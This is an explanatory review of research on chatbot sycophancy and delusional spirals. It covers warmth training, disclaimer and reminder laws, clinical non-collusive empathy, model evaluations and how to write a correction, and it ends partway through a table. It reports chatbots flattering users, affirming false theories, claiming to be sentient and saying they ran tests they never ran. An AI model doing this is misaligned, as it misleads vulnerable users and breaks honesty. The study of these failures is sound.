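In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) retrained five models, including GPT-4o, on real conversations whose replies they had rewritten to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They then asked the original and warm versions the same questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

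The warm versions gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question, 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness but stated no belief, and 12.1 points when the user stated a false belief and also expressed happiness, sadness or anger. In the researchers' example, a user who is feeling down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model answers that it is a sphere, while the warm one sympathises and agrees that it is flat.

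With one exception, the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so they had not become generally less capable. Retraining itself wasn't the cause, because three of the models did about as well as the originals or better when retrained on the same conversations in a cold, concise style. An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), reports that simply instructing two of the models to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

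The result depends partly on how the study defined warmth. Its warm style included empathy and informal language, but also "validating language", which is already close to agreement. A model that learns to validate people's feelings may well validate their claims too. Rewarding a model for sympathizing with the person while plainly disagreeing about the facts might avoid some of the loss, but the study did not test this. It also used single questions, not long conversations.

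For a user in a delusional spiral, the results for emotional messages are the most troubling, because the gap was widest when a message combined an emotion with a false belief. A user who writes "I've given up everything for this, please tell me it's real" is both showing distress and stating a false belief. The study did not examine how a person would have reacted to the correct answer.

### What tone does to the listener

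To measure the effect of tone, researchers have to keep the content of a reply the same and change only its style. Cheng and colleagues did this in one experiment, in which 804 people imagined themselves in somebody else's dispute and read a single reply. The reply either took their side or told them they were in the wrong, in a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. The verdict had a large effect on how right people felt, but the style had no significant effect and didn't significantly change the effect of the verdict.

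This is the most direct evidence here about warm corrections, and it suggests that a friendly tone doesn't weaken them or make them much more effective. It comes from one message about a stranger's quarrel, so it can't show what weeks of friendliness would do. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) also assigned a warm or plain tone at random, but to a chatbot arguing about a fictional budget. The chatbot's arguments were deliberately matters of opinion, so the experiment doesn't test whether warmth helps people accept a fact.

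Hedging is different because it changes what a sentence claims. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) tested AI fact-checks in hedged versions, with phrases such as "I'm not sure" and "It is not clear", and in confident versions, with words such as "undoubtedly". *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) summarises earlier research in which hedged wording lowered people's trust in an answer and confident wording raised it, even when the answer was wrong. This fits the finding that labelling headlines "false" worked, while labelling them "disputed" did little.

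A chatbot should still sound only as certain as its evidence allows. If it hasn't run a program, "I have not tested this" is true and definite, and it tells the user what is missing. "The results may need further validation" wrongly implies that there are results. But there is no real doubt about whether a time can be added to a frequency, so a hedge there would misstate the evidence. Confident wording won't make the correction stand out, since the earlier praise was probably just as confident. At best, it keeps the correction from sounding weaker than the praise it contradicts.

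Researchers have studied bluntness less, partly because blunt replies also tend to be short and leave out the reasons. In the third experiment with the always-right and always-wrong models, some participants saw only a message stating which answer was correct. The message persuaded 17% of them, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. The conversations were gentler, but they also included arguments and a chance to ask questions, so the comparison doesn't show that bluntness itself did any harm.

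A gentle correction can also fail. People sometimes resist a message because they feel that someone is trying to manage them, a response psychologists call *reactance*. *Polite But Boring?* (2026) cites research in which people reacted this way to systems that let a hidden motive slip and so seemed manipulative. A user who reads three paragraphs of praise followed by "however" may decide that the praise was only there to make them accept the correction. They would be partly right, and they might then discount both.

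### Does rapport help a correction or get in its way?

One view is that rapport makes a correction more persuasive, because people listen to those they trust. Sen and Lee cite research in which people accepted corrections from friends more readily than from strangers. Their own correlation supports this view, as does the association between flattery and persuasion. The opposite view is that a chatbot trained to maintain rapport will correct people less often, and that a user who enjoys its approval will find a correction easy to dismiss.

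The best-supported claim is that warmth makes corrections rarer. Ibrahim and colleagues compared versions of the same model that differed only in their training, and found this pattern in all five models they tested. The evidence that rapport makes corrections more persuasive is weaker, because it consists of correlations from a 15-minute chat and from quiz questions. The claim that users dismiss corrections has the least support. Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred the model that took their side, but people may prefer one model and still listen to the other.

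A made-up example shows how these effects trade off. Suppose that a plain chatbot corrects a false belief 80% of the time, lowering the belief by 10 points each time, and affirms it the other 20%, raising it by 10 points. On average, belief falls by 6 points. Now suppose that warmth training cuts the share of corrections by 11 percentage points, in line with the figure from Ibrahim and colleagues, so the chatbot corrects 69% of the time and affirms 31%. For belief to fall by the same average amount, rapport would have to make each correction nearly a third more effective, lowering belief by about 13 points instead of 10. That assumes rapport doesn't also strengthen the affirmations, but people who believe a chatbot more because they like it will presumably believe its affirmations more as well.

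So rapport is worth having only in a chatbot that reliably corrects the user and sticks to the correction. There is no evidence in these studies that such a chatbot would have to be cold. In the experiment that varied style and verdict separately, a friendly reply telling people they were wrong worked about as well as a neutral one. A chatbot could tell the user with the resonance theory that the equation is still meaningless, while also saying that it's sorry and that three weeks is a lot of work to lose.

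## Do standing disclaimers and periodic reminders help?

The company that runs a chatbot can have the app display a notice, which a sycophantic model can't leave out even if it never corrects the user. Fine print warning that the chatbot could make mistakes stayed under all of Allan Brooks's conversations, and New York now requires companion apps to remind people regularly that they aren't talking to a human.

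The drawback of a standing disclaimer is that everyone gets the same one. "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is a grounding statement, but it corrects only the belief that ChatGPT is infallible. It would appear under a valid proof just as it appeared under Brooks's "chronoarithmics", so it is not evidence for or against his theory (its likelihood ratio is exactly 1). It can help only indirectly, by leading the user to give less weight to the chatbot's other messages. A specific correction, such as "Your formula does not break encryption", addresses the false belief directly.

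### What the law requires

New York and California both passed rules on notices in 2025, and California has since replaced part of its own.

| Rule | Who must get the notice | When |
|---|---|---|
| New York, since November 2025 | Every user of an AI companion | At the start (once a day is enough), then at least every three hours |
| California's SB 243, general rule | Users, if a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human | No interval given |
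| California's SB 243, rule for minors | Users the company knows are under 18 | At least every three hours, with a reminder to take a break |
| California's SB 1119, from July 2027 | Users under 18 | "Periodically" during long interactions |

New York's rule covers AI companions, systems that simulate an ongoing, human-like relationship. The official text, New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), requires the notice to make clear that the user "is not communicating with a human". According to JD Supra's *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*, the definition excludes customer-service bots and systems used mainly for research or technical assistance. Lawyers could therefore argue about whether the rule covers a general chatbot like ChatGPT, especially when someone uses it for mathematics.

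An earlier bill in the New York State Senate would have required a second statement, in bold capitals, that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion". In *Ask the expert*, an interview published by Michigan State University, Higley (2026) attributes this wording to the law, but the enacted section doesn't contain it. The statement would have made a difference to some users. In 18 of the 19 logs that Moore and colleagues studied, the chatbot presented itself as sentient. Someone who believes their chatbot is a conscious machine can readily agree that it isn't human, but the second statement would have contradicted their belief.

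California's SB 243, published as California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), gives adults less notice. It requires none for an adult who could reasonably be expected to know that the companion is an AI. An earlier version would have given every user a notice at the start and every three hours, according to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly.

Both states added rules for minors in 2026. California's SB 1119, named after Adam Raine and supported by OpenAI, became law on September 10 (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), deletes the three-hour reminder for minors. From July 1, 2027, it requires the periodic notice instead, along with default limits of one hour per session and two hours per day that only a parent can change. The deletion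 has no separate start date, and most California laws take effect on the January 1 after they are signed. If the deletion does too, California will not require any timed reminder for the first half of 2027.

New York's governor signed a separate law on October 28, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). The law, *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (New York State Senate, 2026), keeps the three-hour notices and takes effect on January 1, 2027. It bars companies from offering minors an AI companion that flatters them or suggests that it is alive. SB 1119 similarly requires reasonable measures against excessive praise and claims of sentience.

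These newer rules target the affirmations themselves, which a notice cannot do. But both states let a company lift the restrictions for users it has established are adults, and Brooks and Jonathan Gavalas were both adults.

### The case for reminders

Supporters of New York's rule accept that users may already know they are talking to an AI. Alex Bores, a member of the state assembly, told Gothamist in *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* that people can know this and still start treating the AI like a human, with emotions to match. He thinks a reminder interrupts their growing attachment. The governor's announcement, which Flack Broadcasting reposted as *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State*, also lists the notices under the heading "Interrupt extended use".

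It's a reasonable argument, because people can know something without having it in mind. The students in the fire experiments, for example, blamed gas cylinders they knew weren't there. An interruption might also give someone a chance to stop for the night.

Notices under New York's rule would have been a small interruption for Brooks. He averaged about 14 hours a day with ChatGPT, so he would have seen up to five notices a day, or about a hundred in all, and ChatGPT would have written roughly 10,000 words between one notice and the next. He would have read each time that he was talking to a machine, which he already knew, and nothing about the mathematics. California's one-hour limit for children will interrupt a conversation more reliably than a notice would, because the session has to end.

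### The case against them

Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology at Michigan State University, argue that mandatory reminders may be useless or even harmful. Their opinion paper, published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026, draws on other people's studies and doesn't test reminders itself.

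UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* begins with several studies in which people in relationships with chatbots became strongly attached to them even though they knew their companions weren't human. Reminders won't help if ignorance isn't the cause of the attachment.

They also suggest that a reminder could deepen the attachment. People confide in chatbots partly because a machine won't judge them, tease them or turn their schoolmates against them. A reminder that the companion isn't human could make them think of this advantage and confide more. In the interview with Higley, Campos-Castillo cites decades of research showing that sharing intimate details strengthens emotional attachment. Research supports the claims that people confide in chatbots for this reason and that confiding strengthens attachment, but the claim that a reminder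 leads people to confide more is a guess.

They also worry that reminders could cause distress. Recent research describes a "bittersweet paradox" in which people get real support from a chatbot but are sad because they know it is artificial. A reminder might make an isolated person lonelier. The most serious risk they raise is that a vulnerable person might think of suicide as a way to join the chatbot in its own reality. They point to a final message in which a young person who died by suicide expressed such a wish. Nothing in the published accounts links that message to a reminder, so it isn't evidence that reminders provoke the wish.

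The two halves of this argument are in some tension, since it's not obvious why a reminder would hurt users if it is useless because they already know what it contains. The best answer is that a familiar fact can still be painful when it comes to mind. But then a reminder might also loosen an attachment, as Bores hopes. Both sides accept that users know they are talking to a machine. They disagree about the effect of reminding them, and neither side has an experiment that shows what it is.

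Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think reminders may do less harm in less emotional conversations, and they want researchers to find out when to send them and when to pause them. Reminders on a fixed three-hour timer appear regardless of whether the user is planning a holiday or describing a traumatic experience.

### Warnings that AI makes mistakes

A notice about accuracy is more relevant to a user with a false theory than one about identity. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 American participants in total, the first of which tested ChatGPT's own notice.

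The 603 people in the first experiment read an article and then rated seven statements about trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for the rich eventually benefit everyone. A control group read an unrelated article about a retired radio host. The others read a one-sided article written by ChatGPT in favour of trickle-down economics, though one group was told that a human had written it. Some people then saw ChatGPT's disclaimer, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Others had first read a 174-word warning that AI systems can reflect human biases and make false claims.

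The article influenced people's answers, and neither notice significantly reduced its influence. For the disclaimer, the results were nearly six times as probable if it had no effect as if it had one. The longer warning lowered people's trust in AI-generated information in general, but they relied on the article about as much as before. The researchers suggest that people had become more suspicious without knowing enough economics to find the flaws. Following advice to "check important info" requires knowledge of the subject, and Brooks similarly lacked the knowledge to check ChatGPT's encryption programs.

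The second experiment, with 620 people, used an article containing invented experts and statistics. It compared a longer warning before the article with a 77-word debunking after it. The debunking, which is the closest thing in these experiments to a correction, said that fact-checkers had found some of the article's arguments misleading and its evidence largely incorrect, and summarised the main criticisms of the theory.

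The debunking significantly reduced the article's influence, by 0.36 standard deviations, but the warning alone again did not. People who received both relied on the article less than people who received only one, and their answers didn't differ significantly from the control group's.

These results favour specific corrections, but not as strongly as the abstract might suggest. The warning alone reduced reliance by 0.25 standard deviations, which narrowly missed statistical significance, and the difference between it and the debunking could easily have been due to chance. The combination worked better than debunking alone, but the difference was only just significant (p = .047). Some influence may also have remained in the combined group, but too little for an experiment of this size to detect.

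Combining a warning with a debunking makes sense given the fire experiments, where a correction worked better when it came with another explanation. The debunking shows people that the article is wrong, and the warning explains how a fluent, confident article could be wrong. Costello and colleagues' successful debriefing also paired a notice with a rebuttal. A standing disclaimer might therefore help more when a correction arrives than in all the time before it. However, participants in the article experiments read the warning minutes before the correction, while a user in a delusional spiral may have stopped noticing the disclaimer weeks earlier.

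### Telling people what the chatbot is for

Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI. In the week before the rule took effect, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether a notice saying so makes people harder to persuade.

They had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. The 60 policies were ones on which people had been relatively easy to persuade in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. The chatbot had instructions to use facts and evidence and to hide its goal. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three groups:

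- The control group saw no notice.
- The second group saw a card with an "AI-generated" label before the chat, and a banner that stayed on the screen throughout.
- The third group saw the same label, but their card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 in the control group and 13.1 points in the group that saw only the label. The experiment was large enough to rule out an effect of the label bigger than 3.7 points in either direction. People had noticed the label, since 97.8% of them recalled it afterwards. In the group that also saw the instructions, support rose by only 6.3 points.

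The simplest explanation is that people didn't need the label to know they were talking to an AI. In every group, including the control group, which saw no label, 98% or 99% of people said they had been talking to an AI chatbot. Nearly 30% of the control group remembered seeing a label. This supports Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's first point in a very different setting, where nobody had time to become attached to the chatbot.

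The instructions, on the other hand, gave people a reason to discount what they were reading. Someone who knows that a chatbot has to argue for a policy knows that it would have produced supporting facts even if the policy were bad. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr draw on an older theory of advertising, in which people resist a message once they recognise the tactic behind it. As that theory predicts, participants who had seen the instructions were more aware that someone had tried to persuade them, argued back more in their minds and found the conversation more manipulative. They didn't leave early, and if anything they wrote slightly more messages.

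About half of the effect remained even after people read that the chatbot was hiding its purpose from them. The disclosure card revealed the goal, the method and the concealment together, so the experiment doesn't show which of these mattered. The instruction to hide the goal may have put people off more than the goal itself.

### What a notice about sycophancy might do

Nobody had instructed ChatGPT to convince Brooks that he had discovered a new mathematics, so there were no such instructions to reveal. The nearest equivalent would be a notice about the chatbot's tendencies, such as "This chatbot often agrees with people when they are wrong." Like the instructions in the British trial, it would partly explain why users get the replies they do.

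A warning about agreement would have another advantage over "ChatGPT can make mistakes", because it casts doubt only on the chatbot's praise. The general warning casts as much doubt on corrections, so a user who takes it seriously might also discount the chatbot's statement that their theory is wrong. In Chandra and colleagues' model, a user who knew that the chatbot flattered gave less weight to its affirmations but not to its corrections.

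Like the general warning, disclosing an intent to persuade also weakens truthful persuasion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that governments using chatbots to inform the public would lose some of their influence too. But in *Just the facts*, belief in conspiracy theories still fell when people knew in advance that the AI aimed to change their minds.

No study described here has tested a notice about sycophancy on people with a false belief, and there are reasons to doubt it would work as well as the disclosure in the British trial. The trial's participants were learning to resist a campaign, whereas a user told to distrust praise has to give up something they enjoy. The trial is slightly reassuring here, because the disclosure's effect did not depend significantly on whether people had initially favoured the policy. But few of them can have cared about the policy as much as Brooks cared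 about his discovery, and he carried on even after he began to suspect flattery.

Reminders could also lose their effect with repetition. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that people may get used to a disclosure they see repeatedly, and their participants saw theirs during a single short chat. No trial appears to have measured the effect of a reminder every three hours for three weeks, though one would be practical. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people to chat with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or to play games, and followed them for three weeks. It was designed to measure the social effects of the chatbot, not the effects of reminders.

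The new laws won't supply the missing evidence either, because they don't require companies to measure whether reading a notice changes what people believe or do. The annual reports that California will require from July 2027 cover crisis referrals and the handling of suicidal thoughts. SB 1119 also requires companies to test, by 2028, whether children and parents can find and use the safety features.

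## What has brought people out of such beliefs, and which replies might do so earlier?

The new laws don't require companies to find out what changes a user's mind, but some people who gave up such a belief have described how it happened. In the most detailed published accounts, the evidence that changed the person's mind came from outside the conversation.

### How people came out

Starting in November 2025, Yang and colleagues interviewed nine people from an online community for those who have been through a delusional spiral. Each interview lasted 60 to 90 minutes. The team had interviewed 15 people by April 8, 2026, but the published findings cover the first nine.

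Participants often began with practical tasks and moved on to emotional support, role play or developing large theories with the chatbot. The chatbot approved so strongly that some came to see it as an "intellectual authority", and some rejected the concerns of their families and others around them. In the team's poster, *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions* (2026), participants speak of "the break" and say things like "I was just wrong", but the poster doesn't explain what caused the break.

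CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* reports that in spring 2025 ChatGPT convinced Micky Small, a 54-year-old writer in Los Angeles, that she was about to meet her soulmate, a woman called Aven. Small had doubts and often asked whether Aven was real, but ChatGPT insisted that she was. In April Small waited for Aven at a beach, and nobody came. About a month later, on ChatGPT's recommendation, she waited at a bookstore an hour and a half from her home. Aven didn't come then either, and Small says her spiral ended there.

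Chad Nicholls, a 50-year-old from Ohio with a background in coding, spent six months working on a therapy chatbot after ChatGPT told him he had discovered a new way to train AI. The software failed when he tested it. He kept asking ChatGPT whether the project was real, and it kept saying yes. Then he saw a television report about Allan Brooks, whose story sounded familiar.

Small and Chad Nicholls both had good evidence against their beliefs before they gave them up, but they took their doubts back to ChatGPT, which reassured them. Small gave up his belief only after a second failed meeting. A story about somebody else seems to have changed Nicholls's mind, much as a second chatbot changed Brooks's. Such a story has an advantage over a failed test because it also explains why the chatbot had been so enthusiastic.

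These accounts can't show that a chatbot's corrections fail, because ChatGPT seems to have made hardly any. Like the donated logs, they leave out anyone who accepted an early correction. They also leave out people who still believe, because those people won't look for a support group. People may also remember one dramatic moment as the turning point even though their doubts had been growing for weeks.

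Accounts of recovery were rare in a larger collection of reports. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports of harm that the Human Line Project gathered through its website, 95 from users and 90 from people close to them. Clinicians found a recovery in eight reports and ongoing symptoms in 30. The chatbot had validated the user's beliefs in 59 reports and challenged them in three.

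These counts can't be read as rates, because all eight recoveries and all three challenges came from users' own reports, and the form for relatives and friends didn't ask about either. The raters also often disagreed about which reports described a recovery (kappa 0.35). Relatives and friends described a loss of insight in 60% of their reports, compared with 22% of users' own. Morrin and colleagues suggest that people who have lost insight may not recognise it, though relatives and friends may also have been reporting more severe cases.

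### Why clinicians seldom contradict a delusion outright

Clinicians have long experience with beliefs that evidence doesn't shift, though a user with a false theory isn't necessarily clinically delusional. Their guidance is to avoid both bluntly confronting such beliefs and agreeing with them. A patient whose psychiatrist says "that isn't true" may become defensive or stop trusting the psychiatrist, and treatment depends on that trust. Aquilina and colleagues cite a study of acute care in which psychiatrists asked what patients believed and how it affected them, but questioned the belief itself only cautiously.

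The recommended alternative is *non-collusive empathy*. The clinician acknowledges that the experience is real to the person, avoids endorsing the belief, and steers the conversation towards coping, safety and professional help. If a patient says the neighbours are listening through the wall, the clinician can respond to the fear by saying "That sounds frightening", but adding "with them listening all night" would also accept the belief.

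Accepting the belief is risky even when the aim is to keep someone safe. Nicholls and colleagues cite work by Maher suggesting that delusional reasoning is often sound apart from its premise, so a chatbot that accepts the premise makes the actions that follow from it look sensible. Gemini 3 Pro accepted the premise of Lee, the fictional user who believed that reality was a simulation. It urged him to stay on his mood stabilisers because, it said, they protected his ability to catalogue glitches in the simulation. If Lee had decided that Gemini misunderstood the simulation, he could have rejected that argument and stopped taking the medication.

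Direct counterevidence lowered belief in the conspiracy trials, but those trials tested volunteers with ordinary false beliefs. The clinical advice concerns patients whose belief may be a symptom of illness, which may explain why the two seem to conflict. A clinician can also wait several sessions before raising a doubt. A chatbot has less time if the user wants a letter to a security agency tonight, because writing the letter would endorse the belief.

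### Can models sympathise without agreeing?

In June 2026 Aquilina and colleagues reported testing whether chatbots can do this. They based 30 fictional users on 40 public cases and gave each user one of three delusional themes: emotional dependence on an AI, a sentient or godlike AI, or a spiritual mission. A language model played each user for 16 turns, with the user growing more distressed as the conversation went on. In the last four turns, the user also spoke of self-harm, suicide or harming others. In a matched version of each conversation, the user was equally distressed but had no delusion.

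The test covered 4,200 conversations with six models. Another language model scored each reply on whether it confirmed the delusion, enabled harm or directed the user towards help. These measures came from *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), an earlier test of how models respond to delusions. The scores agreed well with those of human raters.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5% of their replies. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41%, and three smaller open models in 53% to 61%. When asked to rate users' distress, the weaker models detected it almost as often in delusional users as in the others, but they didn't act on it. In the last four turns, OLMo-3-7B directed users to sources of help at least once in 66% of the conversations without a delusion, but in only 22% of those with one.

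In delusional conversations, longer runs of replies that accepted the user's premise went with fewer referrals to help (a correlation of −0.44), while in the matched conversations they went with slightly more (0.26). Emotional validation went with fewer referrals in both, so that link was not specific to delusions. These correlations don't show that accepting the premise reduced referrals, since a model that is bad at referring people to help may also be bad at questioning what they say.

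The researchers then tried seven changes on the four weaker models. Only one significantly reduced confirmation of delusions. In that version, the model assessed whether the user held a delusional belief, then wrote a recommendation for how to respond before replying. Having the model assess the user's distress before replying made replies less harmful overall, but not when the user was delusional. A fixed safety instruction raised the odds of a referral by about 70% but did not significantly reduce confirmation of delusions. Having the model summarise the conversation before replying lowered the odds of a referral by 39%. The researchers suspect that the model rehearses the delusion when it writes the summary.

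The simulated users reacted to each reply, so conversations under different instructions soon diverged, and the comparisons don't isolate the effect of a single reply. The comparisons also don't measure belief, because the users were language models. They are good evidence that a model needs to recognise a delusion as well as distress, but weaker evidence about which sentences would help a person.

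### Which changes to a reply have support?

A standing instruction to disagree is the easiest change to make. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) includes one in its comparisons that reads in part, "Treat the user's claims as hypotheses to evaluate, not as instructions to agree." *The Silicon Mirror* (2026) reports that an even simpler instruction, to be truthful, cut Claude Sonnet 4's rate of sycophantic answers from 9.6% to 2.1% on 437 questions built around common falsehoods. A more elaborate system reached 1.4%, a difference of only about three questions. But these were factual questions that did not follow weeks of shared enthusiasm. When Luthra told a model partway through a delusional conversation to be honest, the effect wore off within a few turns.

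A fresh conversation removes that history, and it probably helped Brooks. But it is only fresh if nothing carries over from the old one. Small blames her spiral partly on the update that let ChatGPT draw on all her past conversations. John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, told CBS News that resetting a chatbot's memory is one way to reduce the risk of attachment. Pasting in the old chatbot's glowing summary may also reintroduce the problem. Aquilina and colleagues' result for summaries suggests this, although in their test the model was summarising for itself.

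The choice of a second model matters too. When Moore and colleagues replayed excerpts in which the original chatbot had endorsed a delusion, one version of Grok 4.20 endorsed it again in 62.3% of its replies. A user who asked that model for a second opinion could easily become more convinced. A user would do better to state the claim plainly, without the original chatbot's praise, and ask what is wrong with it. No study described here has sent people in a delusional spiral to a second model and measured what they believed afterwards.

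If the user stays in the same conversation, the chatbot can say which of its earlier affirmations it is withdrawing. The two safest models in Nicholls and colleagues' test did this with Lee. GPT-5.2 apologised for not having been firmer. Claude Opus 4.5 usually stopped the exchange, dropped the earlier chatbot's persona, admitted its part in building the delusion and encouraged Lee to seek help from other people. Nicholls and colleagues think this makes a late change of position easier to accept. They are more doubtful about GPT-5.2's attempt to treat the earlier claims as having been metaphors all along. A user who had taken those claims literally, with the chatbot's encouragement, might feel that it was changing its account of what it had said.

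A chatbot has good reason to withdraw specific claims. The user has been counting each affirmation as evidence, and "I never ran that test" removes a piece of that evidence in a way that "be careful" does not. People did accept Drew's correction of its own mistake in Sen and Lee's experiment, but nobody has tested the effect of such an admission after weeks of praise. The wording of an admission could also reinforce a user's belief that the chatbot is conscious. Claude told Lee that it had been "caught up in the beauty" of their framework, which sounds like a confession from someone with feelings. "Those replies were wrong" would be safer for a user with that belief.

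How useful an outside test is depends on its design and on who judges the result. With no conversation history, GPT-5.2 offered Lee some perceptual tests to show that he wasn't living in a simulation. Nicholls and colleagues point out that this relies on a committed believer to interpret the results fairly. Once GPT-5.2 had the history, it refused to help him design experiments. Small's first failed meeting and Chad Nicholls's broken software were in effect tests, but their beliefs survived. A better test would state in advance what result would count against the claim, and someone other than the user or the chatbot would judge it. Even such a test suits a claim about mathematics or software better than a belief that someone is following the user, because testing that belief might mean confronting a stranger.

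The chatbot can also decline to continue the project. When Lee asked for a letter telling his family about the simulation, GPT-5.2 refused and instead drafted a letter that was useful to send, which said that his thoughts had been frightening and that he couldn't carry this alone. Premise acceptance correlates with missing referrals, which gives some reason to stop early, since the chatbot accepts the premise again with every new chapter or diagram it produces. By contrast, a research assistant in Kirgis and colleagues' audit noticed that GPT-5 had redirected a user and reinforced the delusion in the same sentence by using the user's vocabulary. It is unknown whether a refusal changes anyone's belief.

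### What the companies have changed

OpenAI has published the most figures and, according to CBS News, says GPT-5 cut sycophantic replies from 14.5% to less than 6%. It also says it has strengthened responses in long conversations, trained its models to de-escalate, added reminders to take a break and expanded access to crisis hotlines. People who have had severe mental illness themselves are best placed to say which replies might have reached them. But when OpenAI announced in August 2025 that it planned to detect distress better, the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin told Scientific American that such people still seemed to be missing from the work.

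According to Nicholls and colleagues, Anthropic evaluates its models for encouragement of delusions and reported a marked improvement in Claude Opus 4.5 over the previous generation. They found that Google's safety documentation for Gemini 3 Pro focused on catastrophic risks rather than psychological harm to users.

OpenAI said the study of 19 users' logs didn't reflect typical use or its newest models (Business Standard, 2026). The objection was fair, but Moore and colleagues partly answered it by later testing newer models on the same logs. The table shows how often each model repeated a behaviour in excerpts chosen because the original chatbot had shown that behaviour.

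| Model | Endorses the delusion | Ascribes grand significance | Praises or affirms the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 85.4% | 81.8% | 97.9% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 36.7% | 45.1% | 88.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 33.3% | 82.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 22.3% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 6.7% | 61.7% |

GPT-5.4 has almost stopped endorsing delusions in these excerpts. Its remaining delusional behaviour was mostly talk of metaphysical themes. It still praised or affirmed the user in most replies, which may be harmless if it praised something other than the theory.

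The gap between the original chatbots' results and GPT-4o's results on retesting is a reason for caution about all such figures. Part of the gap is inevitable, because the researchers picked the original chatbots' worst moments. But they also suspect that saved memory and hidden instructions made the real app behave worse than the model does in a test.

The companies' and researchers' figures don't show what users believed after reading the replies. A model that endorses delusions less often gives people less reason to believe them, but that doesn't necessarily change the mind of someone who already does.

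### The risk of too much doubt

A chatbot that is quick to suspect delusion will often be wrong, because delusions are rare. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a detector catches 90% of these users and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would flag 630 of the 700 affected and about 10,000 others, so roughly 94% of its flags would be wrong. If the chatbot brought up mental health with everyone flagged, it would mostly be talking to people who didn't need it, such as those writing a novel or thinking aloud about physics.

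Real detectors can be much worse than that. In Aquilina and colleagues' test, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 62% of messages from distressed users without delusions as delusional, while OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the messages that did contain a delusion. Detection also intrudes on users' privacy, as the chat-log researchers acknowledged to Stanford HAI when they recommended filters that flag worrying conversations.

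A chatbot can avoid much of this difficulty by correcting the claim without diagnosing the user. An equation that adds a time to a frequency is meaningless whether a healthy student or someone in a manic episode wrote it, so the chatbot can explain the problem without working out which of them it is talking to. It still has to be right about the equation, and a chatbot told to disagree more will sometimes reject a good idea. Giving a reason the user can check limits the damage, because the user can then show that the objection is mistaken.

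A chatbot's doubt can also be unpleasant to read. When GPT-5 came out, users complained that it was cold and rigid, and OpenAI later tried to restore some warmth. Nicholls and colleagues thought GPT-5.2's long, bulleted replies could still read like a manual. In Aquilina and colleagues' test, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored worse than GPT-5.5 for dismissing the user's emotions (0.71 versus 0.38, where 2 is the worst score), although human raters agreed poorly on that measure.

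Users who dislike being corrected can switch to another chatbot. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred the model that took their side, and United Nations University's *the echo chamber in your pocket* describes this preference as a perverse incentive for companies. The table above shows that some models endorse delusions far more often than others, so a user whose chatbot starts to disagree could move to one that agrees. No study described here has followed people after a correction to see how many switch. If many do, a firm correction would have to persuade them the first time, because they would leave before the chatbot could try again.

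### Rewriting a weak correction

Suppose a user has worked with a chatbot for three weeks on a method that supposedly shrinks every computer file without losing any information. The chatbot has reported a successful test on 10,000 files, which it never ran. The user now wants to patent the method, as some of the people Yang and colleagues interviewed tried to do with their own projects. A weak reply might read:

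> This is remarkable work that could change how the world stores data. Some experts may be sceptical about universal compression, so a little more testing would be wise. Shall I draft the patent application?

The second sentence hints at a problem, but it locates the problem in the experts. A stronger reply might read:

> Your method can't shrink every file. A file is a string of zeros and ones. There are eight possible strings of length three but only seven shorter ones, counting the empty string, so at least two of the eight would have to shrink to the same string, and nobody could tell which one to restore. The same thing happens at every length. Your method may well have shrunk the documents you tried, because ordinary text is full of repetition, which existing compression programs also exploit. I told you the method had shrunk 10,000 files by 40%, but I never ran that test. I also had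 no grounds for calling the method a breakthrough. You've put three weeks into this, and I'm sorry. To check this without relying on me, you could give a friend your program and ask them to make a large file of random data, compress it, and restore it on another computer from the compressed version alone. If the method works, the compressed file will be clearly smaller and the restored file will match the original exactly. I won't draft the patent application, because its main claim is false. I can help you write to anyone you've told about the method, or compare it with existing programs on ordinary text.

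Each change has some support, though none of it comes from people who had spent weeks building a theory with a chatbot:

| Change | Reason for it | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| A plain verdict replaces "experts may be sceptical" | Labelling a claim "false" worked where "disputed" did little | The evidence comes from short labels, not conversations |
| The reply proves the verdict by counting strings | Dialogues with evidence reduced conspiracy beliefs, and removing the evidence removed the effect | Whether this works for a private theory |
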